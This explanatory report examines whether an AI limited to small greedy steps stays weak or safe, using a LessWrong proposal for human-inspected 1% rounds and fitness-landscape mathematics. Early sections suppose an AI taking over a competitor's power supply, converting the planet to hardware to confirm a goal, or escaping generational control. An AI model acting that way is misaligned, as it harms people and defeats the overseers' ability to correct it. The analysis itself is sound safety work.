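# Can iterated local search with small steps reach dangerous capabilities or outcomes?

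## What is the claim that small steps keep an AI weak or safe?

Local search solves problems by repeated small improvements. It starts from one solution, compares it with close variants, moves to one of them and repeats the process. Engineers use it to lay out circuits and plan delivery routes. Training a neural network is also a local search, since each update slightly shifts the network's internal numbers in a direction that should lower its error. Some people in AI safety hope that restricting an AI to small steps, each of which must bring an immediate improvement, might limit its power, the harm it can do, or both.

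A clear statement of that hope comes from the *Superintelligence reading group*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ran on the web forum LessWrong to discuss Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on AI far more capable than people. In the session on capability control, which opened on 8 December 2014, a participant asked what would go wrong if an AI pursued an objective X, such as a factory's output, in small steps. The AI would work until it was 99.95% sure that it had improved X by at least 1%, then halt so that the programmers could inspect the result. They would let it go on for another 1% unless things were heading somewhere bad, in which case they would have lost little. The participant saw no reason for the AI to resist the halts, because its goal would end with the next 1%, even though it could foresee the later rounds and make them easier by preparing now.

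When another member queried the wording, the participant restated the idea as "a hill climbing algorithm, with a human step in the for loop" (a for loop is a programmer's instruction to repeat something). The AI computes an action with a small effect on the world, people evaluate it and either carry it out or adjust the AI, and the cycle repeats. In the original version the AI acted and people then looked at what had happened, whereas here it only suggests actions and people must approve them first. This seems safer, but it asks more of the people, who have to judge an action by predicting its consequences instead of observing them.

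The participant granted that greedy algorithms are not very powerful but was more worried about safety. They pointed out that evolution is also greedy, yet it produced humans. Would using a highly capable AI to hill climb destroy the world, and if so, why?

### A landscape with eight solutions

An invented example helps define the terms. A program has three optional features, A, B and C, each of which can be on or off. That makes eight possible versions, and a test gives each version a score.

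| Features on | Score | Scores one switch away |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | A 14, B 11, C 12 |
| A | 14 | none 10, AB 15, AC 13 |
| B | 11 | none 10, AB 15, BC 20 |
| C | 12 | none 10, AC 13, BC 20 |
| AB | 15 | A 14, B 11, ABC 12 |
| AC | 13 | A 14, C 12, ABC 12 |
| BC | 20 | B 11, C 12, ABC 12 |
| ABC | 12 | AB 15, AC 13, BC 20 |

The table shows a complete *landscape*, which consists of the possible solutions, their scores, and which of them are neighbours. Two solutions are neighbours here if they differ in one feature. BC is the *global peak*, the best solution in the landscape. AB is a *local peak*, because no allowed step improves it, although a better solution exists elsewhere.

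A search is *greedy* if it accepts only changes that immediately improve the score. A strictly greedy search always takes the best change available. Starting with every feature off, it switches on A (from 10 to 14), then B (to 15), and then stops. A search that accepts any improvement might switch on C first, which gains 2 points instead of 4 but leads to BC and a score of 20. So the strict rule can do worse than a looser one, as it does here by taking the largest gain first.

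Getting from AB to BC means switching A off and C on. In either order, the program passes through a version that scores lower, 11 or 12, and a greedy search rejects both. If a single step could change two features, BC would be a neighbour of AB and the search would no longer be trapped at AB. Whether a solution is a local peak depends on both the scores and the allowed step size, so limiting the step size also affects where the search can get stuck.

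Eight versions are easy to score one by one. With 300 features there are more than 10^90 versions, too many for any computer to score, but each version still has only 300 neighbours. Local search is attractive because one step takes little computation even when the number of versions is enormous.

In this report, "iterated local search" means local search repeated over many rounds. It is also the name of a specific algorithm, which this report calls "climb-perturb-climb". That algorithm climbs to a local peak, makes a larger random jump, climbs again, and then decides which of the two peaks to continue from. If it is stuck at AB, it might flip all three features at once, land on C at 12 points, and climb from there to BC. It accepts a worse score for a while after the jump, which a purely greedy search never does.

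### What the restriction restricts

"Only small steps" can be a rule about how people build or train an AI, about how the AI acts on the world, or about how far ahead it optimises. People who like the idea often switch between these meanings, but a guarantee about one does not carry over to the others.

A chess program trained through millions of tiny adjustments to a neural network can still look far ahead when it plays, and may give up its queen to win fifteen moves later. Conversely, developers could put a system through an enormous training run and still get one that picks whatever looks best one move from now. And a system that takes only small actions may be choosing each of them as part of a long plan, unless something about its goal prevents that.

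The reading-group proposal restricts action and foresight. It covers almost nothing about building, because it assumes a highly capable AI already exists and is about how to use it. It therefore differs from simpler searches in its *proposer*, which is whatever suggests the next change. Unlike random mutation, the proposer in evolution, this AI may understand the landscape better than the people checking it, so even a small action it proposes could be very well chosen.

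*Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* describes an argument Gillen used to make, including in a public talk to people learning about alignment, that a language model would stay safe if it were given only a small amount of fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. The argument was that a language model starts out as a "simulator", which imitates many kinds of text and pursues no goals of its own, and that a little extra training cannot move it far from there. Gillen now thinks this was wrong because it ignored that the finished system was supposed to have useful superhuman abilities. Such abilities need some internal model of why certain actions lead to certain outcomes, which is already a kind of goal-directedness. If that is right, the amount of fine-tuning is a poor measure of safety, because any amount that produces the useful abilities also moves the system away from harmless imitation,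 and any smaller amount leaves it unable to do the job.

### Small in what sense?

The word "small" hides a similar problem. A step can be a small edit, a small gain or a small effect on the world.

The eight-version example shows that the size of an edit doesn't determine the size of the gain. Switching on C is always the same edit, but it adds 2 points when the other features are off, adds 9 when only B is on, and subtracts 3 when A and B are both on. In real software, changing one character can turn a program that deletes files older than a year into one that deletes files newer than a year.

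The same gap appears in a more technical version of the idea, which limits how far each update may move the AI's behaviour from that of a version known to be safe. A common yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are, averaged here over the situations the AI meets. Suppose an update changes behaviour in only one situation out of 10,000, where an action that had a chance of about two in a billion becomes certain. The divergence in that situation is about 20 (the natural logarithm of one over the old probability), but the average over all situations is 0.002, which looks like almost no change even if the new action is catastrophic. A random change of that size would probably miss the dangerous action, but a process that optimises within the limit might find it.

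A small gain can also come with a large effect on the world. A factory's output might rise by 1% because someone oiled a machine, or because the AI took over a competitor's power supply. The reading group participant noticed this, and gave as the best answer to the original question that an easier goal does not always make an AI change the world less. The halting rule sets the gain at 1% and the AI's confidence that the gain is real at 99.95%, but neither number measures side effects. In the restated version, people are supposed to keep the effect small by judging each action, so the scheme's safety depends on their judgement and hardly at all on the 1%.

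### How far 1% at a time can go

Small gains can compound into a large one. If every round multiplies a quantity by 1.01, then after *n* rounds it is 1.01^*n* times its starting value, and reaching a multiple *M* takes ln *M* / ln 1.01 rounds. The quantity doubles in about 70 rounds and grows a hundredfold in about 463. If each round instead added 1% of the *original* amount, doubling would take 100 rounds and a hundredfold increase would take 9,900. Compounding is faster because each 1% is taken of a larger amount. Once the quantity has reached a hundred times its starting value, the next 1% step is as large as the entire starting value.

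The calendar time depends mostly on how long people take to inspect each round. At a week per round, 463 rounds take almost nine years, and at an hour per round they take less than three weeks.

All of this assumes that the gains continue, which requires three things. First, another improving step has to exist. At AB there was none, so compounding stopped after two rounds. Second, the search has to find that step in the time available, which may be hard if only one neighbour in a billion is better and each test takes a day. Third, the gains must not shrink to almost nothing.

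The effect of shrinking gains is easy to underestimate. If the first gain is 1% and each later gain is 99% of the one before (1%, 0.99%, 0.9801%, and so on), the quantity keeps improving forever but never exceeds about 2.7 times its starting value. If the gains instead fall as 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4%, and so on, there is in principle no ceiling, but doubling takes on the order of 10^30 rounds. An observer who saw only the first ten rounds of the first series would find it hard to distinguish from steady compounding.

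Some quantities cannot compound for long. If a system answers half the questions on a test correctly and its score grows by 1% of its current value each round, it reaches a perfect score within 70 rounds. Its underlying ability may not have reached a limit, though, because the test may lack harder questions.

### Limited capability and limited harm

The claim is both that small greedy steps cannot produce great capability and that they cannot do great harm, whatever they produce. These are separate claims, and they are in some tension for anyone who wants to use such an AI. If the first were true without exception, the AI would be as safe as a weak tool, but only about as useful. The proposal is attractive because it seems to offer a lot of useful work over many rounds, with little that can go wrong in any one of them.

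The best reason to expect limited capability is that many valuable designs work only when several parts are in place together. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) contrasts evolution with a human programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in one afternoon. People can make a part to fit another part that does not exist yet, and they can change several interdependent parts at once. A search that accepts one small change at a time, and only if it immediately improves the score, can do neither, so it misses any design whose unfinished stages score worse than what it already has. The strength of this argument depends on how common such designs are among the ones that matter, and on what proposes the changes. A capable AI could work out all hundred parts in advance and submit them as one step, if the rule about step size allows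 it.

The argument that harm would be limited starts from what the AI stands to gain. *Chaining the evil genie*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an AI with access to a paperclip factory and the goal of building exactly one paperclip. Even if it could subjugate humanity, it would have no reason to, because it could simply use the factory. In general, if an AI gains nothing by exceeding its target, taking over the world is worth no more to it than reaching the target by ordinary means, so it will use ordinary means as long as they are easier. The reading group's 1% is a target of this kind, but the programmers renew it after every halt, so the argument has to hold each time. It is very convincing for the first paperclip but less so for the four-hundredth round, when the easy improvements are gone and gaining another 1% by ordinary means may have become harder than taking over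 the world.

A limited target may also leave the AI with a motive to keep checking that it has succeeded. *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals* discusses J. Dmitri Gallow's example of a superintelligent AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gallow argues that hoarding resources would just delay the milk. The paper replies that the AI might deliver the milk first and then convert the planet into computing hardware to confirm that it really had. A deadline helps, because an AI that only wants to deliver milk within the next ten minutes has little time for such projects. The reading-group rule has no deadline, but it requires 99.95% confidence rather than certainty, which should end the checking quickly if X is something like a count of paperclips. If X is vaguer, such as customer satisfaction, gaining the last fraction of a per cent of confidence could take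 more effort than the improvement itself.

The claim that harm stays limited also rests on inspection between steps, and some people extend this reasoning from single actions to whole generations of AI. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* quotes and disputes the argument that each generation of controllable AIs can help people control the next, so that the process might continue indefinitely, up to very high levels of capability. Like a proof by induction, this argument requires every handover from one generation to the next to go well. If each handover independently has a 99% chance of going well, the chance that 70 in a row go well is slightly under one half. Over the same 70 rounds, gains of 1% per round would double the capability being controlled.

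## When does a local search get stuck?

Small gains can add up only while some allowed step still improves the score. How soon such steps run out depends mainly on how the effects of different changes combine. Most of the mathematics comes from evolutionary biology, where a solution is a genetic sequence, a step is a mutation and the score is fitness, roughly the number of offspring an organism can expect. The results also apply to anything built from on/off choices, like the program with three features. With *L* choices, there are 2^*L* solutions, each with *L* neighbours.

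### Two extremes

In an *additive* landscape, each choice adds or subtracts a fixed amount whatever the other choices are, so a search can correct the wrong choices one at a time in any order. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (Krug and Oros, 2023) points out that any rule that accepts improvements and rejects everything else therefore leads to the global peak. About half of the *L* choices are wrong at a random start, so the climb takes about *L*/2 steps. With 100 binary choices, a search takes about 50 steps to reach the best of about 10^30 solutions.

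At the other extreme, every solution has its own random score, unrelated to the scores of its neighbours. Biologists call this the House of Cards model, because a single mutation can bring down everything built so far. A solution is a local peak if it scores higher than all *L* of its neighbours. Each of these *L* + 1 solutions is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that a given solution is a peak is 1/(*L* + 1). With *L* = 100, about one solution in 101 is a local peak, so there are roughly 10^28 peaks.

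Climbs on such a landscape are short. *Phase transition in random adaptive walks on correlated fitness landscapes* (Park, Szendro and colleagues, 2014) gives the average length as about ln *L* + 0.099 steps if the search picks at random among the improving neighbours. Starting from the worst possible solution adds only about one step. A strictly greedy search stops after about 1.7 steps, however large *L* is. For *L* = 100, the table combines these lengths with the heights from *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (Nowak and Krug, 2015).

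| Landscape and rule | Average steps | Where the climb ends, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, any improving step | 50 | the global peak |
| Random, always the best step | 1.7 | above 99.6% of solutions |
| Random, any improving step with equal chance | 4.7 | above 99.4% of solutions |
| Random, always the smallest improvement | 50 | above 99.0% of solutions |

On the random landscape, a climb that always takes the smallest available improvement is about thirty times longer than one that always takes the largest, and it ends slightly lower. So a long run of improvements is no evidence that a search is reaching an unusually high point.

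The percentages in the last column also make the solutions look closer to the best one than they are. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a solution that beats 99.6% of the others is about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, while the best of 10^30 solutions is about 11.5 above it.

### When one change depends on another

The two landscapes differ in *epistasis*, which means that the effect of one change depends on which other changes are already present. The additive landscape has none. In the eight-version example from the previous section, the gain or loss from switching on C depends on whether A and B are on. Epistasis that changes only the size of a gain does not block a greedy search. The search can get stuck when epistasis turns a helpful change into a harmful one, which biologists call sign epistasis.

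Separate peaks come from *reciprocal sign epistasis*, where each of two changes reverses the effect of the other. With B already on, adding A raises the program's score from 11 to 15 and adding C raises it from 11 to 20, but adding both raises it only to 12. Each change helps on its own and hurts when the other is already present. The two good versions, AB and BC, are therefore two changes apart, and both versions between them, B and ABC, score lower.

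*Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications* describes a simple way this can happen in biology. Suppose an organism does best with a medium level of some protein's activity. One mutation raises the activity and another lowers it, and either alone halves the organism's fitness. Together they cancel out, so the double mutant is about as fit as the original, but a lineage that acquires the mutations one at a time must first pass through a form that is half as fit.

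A landscape without ties can have several peaks only if it has reciprocal sign epistasis somewhere. *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions* (Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova, 2022) extended this earlier result by showing that *n* peaks require at least *n* − 1 squares with reciprocal sign epistasis. Such a square does not guarantee several peaks, because a change to a third feature may lead uphill from one of its high corners. In the eight-version example, the versions with C on form another of these squares, with AC (13) and BC (20) at its high corners, but AC is not a local peak because switching C off leads to A at 14.

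With enough choices this can happen almost everywhere. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, review a result that allows a landscape to have a single peak even though almost any two choices picked at random show reciprocal sign epistasis. Counting bad interactions therefore doesn't reveal how many peaks there are. (A single peak is no guarantee of a short climb either, since the path to it can be too long to finish.)

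### Ruggedness is a poor guide

*Ruggedness* is how far a landscape departs from a single smooth hill, and people often measure it by counting local peaks. Two standard models show that having fewer peaks doesn't always make the best one easier to reach.

The *NK model*, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the 1980s, makes the total score a sum of contributions. Each contribution depends on a small group of *k* choices and has a random value for every setting of that group. With *k* = 1 the landscape is additive, and with *k* = *L* it is completely random. (Kauffman's *K* leaves out one member of the group, so it equals *k* − 1.)

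When 100 choices are arranged in 50 separate pairs (*k* = 2), a formula in Krug and Oros gives an average of (4/3)^50 local peaks. That is about 1.8 million, far fewer than the 10^28 of the random landscape. But a greedy search that starts with all 100 choices wrong will almost certainly get stuck. Each pair has a one-in-three chance that its fully wrong setting scores higher than both half-corrected settings, and the search can never repair such a pair. The chance that all 50 pairs avoid this trap is (2/3)^50, less than two in a billion.

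On the random landscape, the chance that an uphill path leads from the farthest start to the global peak is about 12% when *L* is large. These paths often include detours, in which the search changes a choice and later changes it back. Detours help because each change elsewhere gives the solution new neighbours with new scores. They don't help in the paired landscape, because changes in the other 49 pairs don't affect the stuck pair. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) describes how such fixed traps divide a landscape into regions with no uphill path between them. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) showed that the chance of an uphill path across the whole landscape falls exponentially as *L* grows for a large class of sparse interaction patterns, not only for separate pairs.

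The average number of paths can also be a poor guide to what a typical landscape contains. *Evolutionary accessibility of mutational pathways* (2011) derives that the random landscape has an expected number of exactly 1 uphill path without detours from the farthest start. At *L* = 100, only about 5% of random landscapes have any such paths, so the average comes from a few landscapes with many. In the paired landscape, the average is around 10^143, even though almost every individual landscape has none.

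A search that gets stuck can still do well. If the values for each pair are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a strictly greedy climb from a random start reaches the global peak only about 1.3% of the time. But on average only four of the 50 pairs end up in the wrong setting, and the search achieves about 94% of the available gain. For most practical purposes, the share of the gain achieved matters more than whether the search found the single best solution.

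Always taking the largest improvement can also lead to a worse result when the groups overlap. Nowak and Krug simulated landscapes with 256 choices, where each choice's partners were picked at random. For some group sizes, the search that always took the smallest improvement ended higher than the one that took the largest.

The *Rough Mount Fuji model* adds a steady slope to the completely random landscape, so that each choice that matches a reference solution raises the score by a fixed amount *c*. In *On the existence of accessible paths in various models of fitness landscapes*, Hegarty and Martinsson (2012) proved that for any fixed *c* above zero, the chance that at least one uphill path leads all the way to the reference solution approaches 1 as *L* grows. The landscape can still have an enormous number of local peaks.

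Even if a path exists, the search may not follow it. Park and colleagues found that the length of a random climb depends on how often the random part of the score takes extreme values. If extremes are rarer than in an exponential distribution, any slope eventually makes the climb's length proportional to *L*. If they are more common, the length grows only like ln *L* however steep the slope, because the search soon lands on an unusually high score and gets stuck there. For an exponential distribution, the outcome depends on whether *c* is larger or smaller than the average random contribution. So Hegarty and Martinsson's result is more encouraging for someone who can plan a route than for someone who picks improving steps at random.

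Counting peaks misses these differences. In their review, Srivastava and colleagues propose instead measuring the average height of the peaks that a search reaches, relative to the global peak. They simulated several kinds of small landscape, each with four positions and four options per position, and in most of them the number of peaks was only weakly correlated with this measure. Chaturvedi (2026), in *Architecture-dependent Effects of Trade-offs on Evolutionary Navigability and Epistasis*, similarly found that when the choices affected the score through several layers of random connections, some landscapes with few local peaks still had few uphill routes from low scores to high ones.

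Some interactions make peaks easier to reach. Suppose that switching on a feature helps less, or hurts more, the more features are already on. At a local peak, each feature that is on must be helping, because otherwise switching it off would improve the score. It would have helped even more with fewer other features on. A search that starts with everything off can therefore switch on that peak's features in any order and improve at every step. Krug and Oros show that landscapes with this easy access can have almost as many peaks as any landscape could. For *L* = 100, the limit is about 10^29 peaks, or 8% of all solutions. A greedy search can reach any of these peaks, but it is not guaranteed to end on a high one.

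### Why many dimensions help

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced fitness landscapes in the early 1930s and worried that species would get stuck on "innumerable" separate peaks. Fellow geneticist Ronald Fisher replied in a 1931 letter that true peaks should be rare. When there are many directions to move in, a point that looks like a peak in some of them usually has a way up in another.

The random landscape supports part of Fisher's reply. With 10 on/off choices, one solution in 11 is a peak, and with 100 choices, one in 101. The total number of peaks still grows, because the number of solutions grows faster than the fraction that are peaks shrinks. Adding options to each choice does more to open uphill paths than adding choices. If each choice has four options, as in DNA, instead of two, the chance of an uphill path from the farthest start to the global peak rises from about 12% to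 about 49%. The extra options create *bypasses*, in which the search gets around a blocked direct route by first changing a choice to a third option.

The bypasses depend on how far one step can go. The 49% figure assumes that a step can replace any option with any other. A search could instead be limited to turning one dial by one notch per step, where each dial has three or more settings. Krug and Oros report that on a large random landscape of this kind, uphill paths that take every dial from one end to the other disappear. The solutions and scores are the same in both cases, and only the limit on step size differs.

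More routes to the best solution do not always make a search more likely to find it. The review by Srivastava and colleagues describes Rough Mount Fuji simulations in which extra options created more uphill paths to the global peak but even more to other peaks, so a smaller share of the paths led to the global peak.

A search can also gain neighbours by moving without improving. Many different programs do the same thing, and many genetic sequences produce the same molecule. A connected set of solutions that behave identically is a *neutral network*. A search can drift across it without lowering its score, and each new position has different neighbours. If a program has neighbours that behave in 20 other ways, and each behaviour has a random score, the chance that none of them is better is 1/21. If the search can drift through a network of equivalent programs whose neighbours behave in 400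 other ways, the chance falls to 1/401.

Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, derived this rule and checked it in simulations on nine mappings, including models of how RNA and proteins fold. They also found that networks with more distinct neighbours form higher peaks when they do form peaks, because a peak must be fitter than all of its neighbours.

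Drifting takes time, however. In one simulated landscape of branching, insect-like figures called biomorphs, 32% of climbs were still going after a million steps, typically because they were wandering around a large neutral network. The other 68% ended on a local peak. A rule that accepts only *strict* improvements prevents drifting entirely. If an AI's search follows such a rule, changing it to allow ties could make the search much more powerful, even though each extra step seems to achieve nothing.

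### How big should a random step be?

On/off choices hide one aspect of step size, because every step changes one choice completely. Fisher's *geometric model* uses continuous traits instead. An organism is a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one for each trait, and its fitness depends only on its distance *d* from a single best point. A mutation moves it a distance *r* in a random direction. The chance that the mutation is an improvement is approximately

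P(improvement) = 1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*d*),

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable, with average 0 and standard deviation 1, is below *x*.

The formula follows from geometry. If θ is the angle between the step and the line to the best point, the step ends closer to that point only if cos θ is greater than *r*/(2*d*). When the number of dimensions *n* is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given line, and cos θ is close to normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 1/√*n*. So most of a random step goes sideways, and the sideways part always increases the distance.

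With 100 traits and a distance of 1 to the best point, a random step of 0.02 helps about 46% of the time, a step of 0.2 about 16%, and a step of 0.6 about 0.1%. Even the step of 0.6 is only 60% as long as the distance to the best point. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (2016) states that useful random steps must have a size of around *d*/√*n* or less, where *d* is that distance and *n* is the number of traits. This limit is about 0.1 here, and it shrinks as mutations affect more traits at once.

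Fisher concluded that adaptation consists of very many tiny changes. Motoo Kimura later pointed out that a tiny improvement is easily lost. A new mutation starts in a single organism, which may leave no offspring by bad luck, and a slight advantage does little to prevent that. Mutations of intermediate size therefore contribute most to adaptation. Suppose mutations of sizes 0.02, 0.2 and 0.6 arise equally often, and an improvement's chance of spreading is proportional to how much closer it brings the organism to the best point. A mutation of size 0.2 is then about 2.4 times as likely to help and spread as one of size 0.02, although it helps only a third as often. A mutation of size 0.6 is about one-thirtieth as likely to help and spread as one of size 0.02.

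H. Allen Orr studied the whole climb to the best point and found that both were partly right. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that the mutations that spread early, when the organism is far from the best point, are much larger than Fisher expected, and that later ones are smaller as the organism gets closer and overshooting becomes more likely. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* adds that their expected size falls by a roughly constant proportion at each step. The gains in the previous section shrank in the same pattern, but here the gains shrink because the organism is approaching the best point.

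Kimura's correction applies outside biology whenever tests are noisy. If a program's test score varies by 1% from run to run, a real gain of 0.1% is hard to distinguish from luck. A search with very small steps may therefore discard good changes and keep bad ones.

Fisher's percentages also depend heavily on the direction being random. A step aimed straight at the best point always helps if it is shorter than 2*d*, as a step of 0.6 is here. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) makes a related comparison with updates that follow the local slope. These always point uphill, so a short enough one always improves the score, whereas even a very short random step fails about half the time. Neural networks train in roughly this way, though each update uses only a noisy estimate of the slope. A better proposer can therefore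 make much larger steps useful on the same landscape.

### Getting off a peak

A search that has run out of improving steps can start again somewhere else. *Restarts* work well if good peaks are easy to reach. In the landscape of 50 pairs, a greedy climb reaches the global peak about 1.3% of the time, so finding it should take about 78 random starts on average. With 500 pairs, the chance per climb falls to about 10^−19, which makes restarting impractical.

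*Perturbation*, as in the climb-perturb-climb method, keeps most of what the search has already achieved. On the 500 pairs, the random jump needs to be only a single wrong step. If that step breaks up a stuck pair, the best next step finishes correcting the pair; if it breaks up a correct pair, the best next step restores it. By going through all 1,000 choices in order, the search reaches the global peak after at most 1,000 trials, compared with roughly 10^19 restarts. This case is unusually easy because the search can repair each pair without disturbing the others, but it shows how much a greedy search can gain from accepting one bad step at a time.

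Larger steps would also work. If a step can change one or two choices, the search can repair any pair directly, and the paired landscape has only one peak. But this requires more testing, because with 100 choices each solution has 5,050 neighbours instead of 100. In general, steps should be large enough to change at once all the parts that only work together, but the number of possible steps grows very quickly with their size.

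*Simulated annealing*, named after the slow cooling of hot metal, allows bad steps during the climb itself. The search always accepts improvements, and it accepts a change that lowers the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/*T*). The "temperature" *T* starts high and gradually falls, so the search wanders widely at first and later settles on a peak. In the eight-version example, the route from AB to BC that loses the fewest points starts with a 3-point loss. When that step comes up, the search accepts it 37% of the time at *T* = 3, about 5% at *T* = 1, and about once in 20,000 at *T* = 0.3. Very slow cooling guarantees that the search ends at the global peak, but usually takes far too long to be practical. Chaturvedi used a similar rule at a fixed temperature, and the searches still sometimes got stuck below the best score.

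A population can cross a valley even though most of its members stay on the peak. For example, a population of 100 million bacteria might be on a local peak, with a better variant two mutations away. Say the intermediate form is 10% less fit, and each mutation happens once in a million births. Selection removes the intermediate form, but mutation keeps producing it, so about 1,000 bacteria have it at any time. About once every 1,000 generations, one of them has an offspring with the second mutation. If that offspring's descendants survive the first few generations, they can take over. Biologists call this *stochastic tunnelling*. Selection favours the fitter form throughout, and the population's average fitness barely falls, so someone who monitored only the average wouldn't notice that some bacteria had become less fit.

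Population size therefore matters, although larger is not always better. The review by Srivastava and colleagues describes simulations in which the first peak a population reached was often highest at an intermediate population size. In small populations, harmful mutations sometimes spread by chance, which leads to more exploration, while in large ones selection favours the biggest improvements. Very large populations become less predictable again because they produce so many double mutants. Sexual reproduction speeds up the climb by combining improvements from different parents, but once a population is on a peak, sexual reproduction tends to break up the rare combinations of mutations that could lead off it.

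### How good is an ordinary local peak?

Getting stuck matters little if most places where a search can get stuck are nearly as good as the best solution. The best-studied example is the *travelling-salesman problem*, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 1,000 cities, the number of possible round trips has more than 2,500 digits, and a random one is over twenty times as long as the shortest.

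A simple local search for a short tour of many cities removes two links from a tour and reconnects the pieces the other way round, as long as this makes the tour shorter. In the 1990s, David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch compared many such methods on randomly placed cities, starting from fairly good tours and measuring the results against a calculated lower limit on the length of the best tour. When no exchange of two links helped any more, tours were about 5% above the limit. Exchanging three links reduced this to about 3%, and the Lin–Kernighan method, which chains several exchanges into one longer move, reduced it to about 2%. The best tours are about 0.7% above the limit, so the tours where these searches got stuck were only about 4%, 2% and 1% longer than the best ones. Repeatedly perturbing the tour and searching again closed most of the remaining gap.

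The traveling salesman problem is well suited to small steps. The length of a link does not depend on the rest of the tour, so a search can fix a bad detour in one region without making another region worse. Good tours also tend to share most of their links, so a search that has found one good tour already has many of the links in the best one. Greedy steps do well here even though there are many tours and many local peaks, so large numbers of both are not enough to show in advance that a local search will do badly.

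Whether a 4% gap from the best solution matters depends on the task. A delivery company whose routes are slightly too long uses a little more fuel. But if a solution either works or doesn't, as with a program that must recover a secret key, one with a nearly optimal score may be useless.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 *no-free-lunch theorem* may seem to rule out such successes. It covers every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of solutions. If every assignment counts equally, all search methods that never test the same solution twice perform equally well on average, for any number of tests. A greedy search does no better on average than picking solutions at random or always moving to the worst neighbour.

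On the random landscape with *L* = 100, a strictly greedy climb tests about 270 solutions before it stops, and ends on one that beats about 99.6% of all solutions. The best of 270 solutions picked at random would also beat about 99.6%. Climbing does no better than random picking here because a solution's score is unrelated to its neighbours' scores.

The theorem does not imply that local search fails on real problems, because real problems are not a fair sample of all possible assignments of scores. Almost all of those assignments are pure noise, and describing one for 100 on/off choices would take a list of about 10^30 unrelated numbers. In contrast, the length of a tour or the speed of a program follows from a short set of rules, which usually give similar solutions similar scores. There are exceptions, such as guessing a password, where a nearly correct guess may score no better than any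 other wrong guess. The theorem therefore does not support a general claim that small steps are weak or that they are powerful. Either claim needs evidence about the particular landscape and about what proposes the steps.

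## How long can a climb take?

Some searches fail because the climb is too long to finish, even though every solution they visit has a better neighbour. A search that accepts only improvements never visits the same solution twice, so with 100 on/off choices a climb could in principle take about 10^30 steps. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built a landscape with an uphill path through every one of its solutions. A strictly greedy search avoids that path and reaches the peak quickly, but on some other landscapes every uphill path is long.

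### Finding any peak at all

In 1988 David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined a class of problems called *polynomial local search*, or PLS. A problem belongs to PLS if a computer can quickly produce a starting solution, score any solution, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Solving the problem means finding any local peak, however low, by any method.

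Each step therefore takes little computation, but the whole climb may take a lot. A problem is *PLS-complete* if it is among the hardest in PLS, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no PLS-complete problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved it.

Kaznatcheev (2013) proved in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* that finding a local peak in the NK model is PLS-complete if each contribution to the score depends on at least three choices (*K* ≥ 2). With *K* = 1, as in the landscape of 50 pairs, a computer can find even the global peak in polynomial time.

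The proof starts from a problem that Alejandro Schäffer and Yannakakis showed to be PLS-complete in 1991. The problem is a list of conditions, such as "A is on or B is off", each worth a set number of points. For each condition, Kaznatcheev adds an extra choice whose contribution also depends on the two choices in the condition, which gives groups of three. Each extra choice also adds a point when it is on, so all of them are on at any peak. Once they are on, the uphill steps in the NK landscape match those in the original problem one for one.

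Schäffer and Yannakakis had also found starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long, so some NK landscapes have them too. A search from such a start needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps to reach any peak, where *n* is the number of choices and *c* is a constant above zero. A better proposer doesn't help if it may make only single switches that improve the score, because every path open to it is that long.

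### Missing a short path

A better proposer can help when a short path exists but is hard to find. Kaznatcheev adapted a theorem by Jiří Matoušek and Tibor Szabó about landscapes with a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis. Every solution in them has an uphill path to the peak that corrects one wrong choice per step, so *n* steps are always enough. But from almost any start, a search that picks at random among the improving neighbours takes at least e^(*c* · *n*^(1/3)) steps, again for some constant *c* above zero. This bound is squared when the number of choices is multiplied by eight, and it eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*, although it grows more slowly than 2^*n*.

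A greedy search, which always takes the largest improvement, can also fail. The review by Srivastava and colleagues describes single-peaked landscapes, published by Kaznatcheev in 2019, on which such a search cannot reach the peak in polynomial time. On one landscape from that work, with just 120 choices, evolution would need more seconds to reach the peak than have passed since the Big Bang, even if a new set of mutants appeared every second and the winner immediately took over the population.

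### A simple landscape where every path is long

Sparse interactions are enough to create these landscapes. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, January 2026) shows this with a landscape built from a chain of blocks, each with eight on/off choices.

*Pathwidth* measures how closely a network of interactions resembles a line. It is defined using a window that slides along the network from one end to the other. Choices that interact must be in the window together at some point, and a choice that has left the window cannot come back. The pathwidth is the largest number of choices the window has to hold at once, minus one. A pathwidth of three therefore means that someone could work through the whole problem in order while looking at no more than four choices at a time.

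The first block in the chain makes four changes and then has to wait while the rest of the chain completes its whole climb. It makes four more changes, waits while the rest of the chain climbs back to where it started, and makes its last two. Going back is also uphill, because the first block's changes have reversed which settings of the next block score better. If *T*(*m*) is the number of steps for *m* blocks, then

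*T*(*m*) = 10 + 2*T*(*m* − 1), with *T*(1) = 10, which gives *T*(*m*) = 10(2^*m* − 1).

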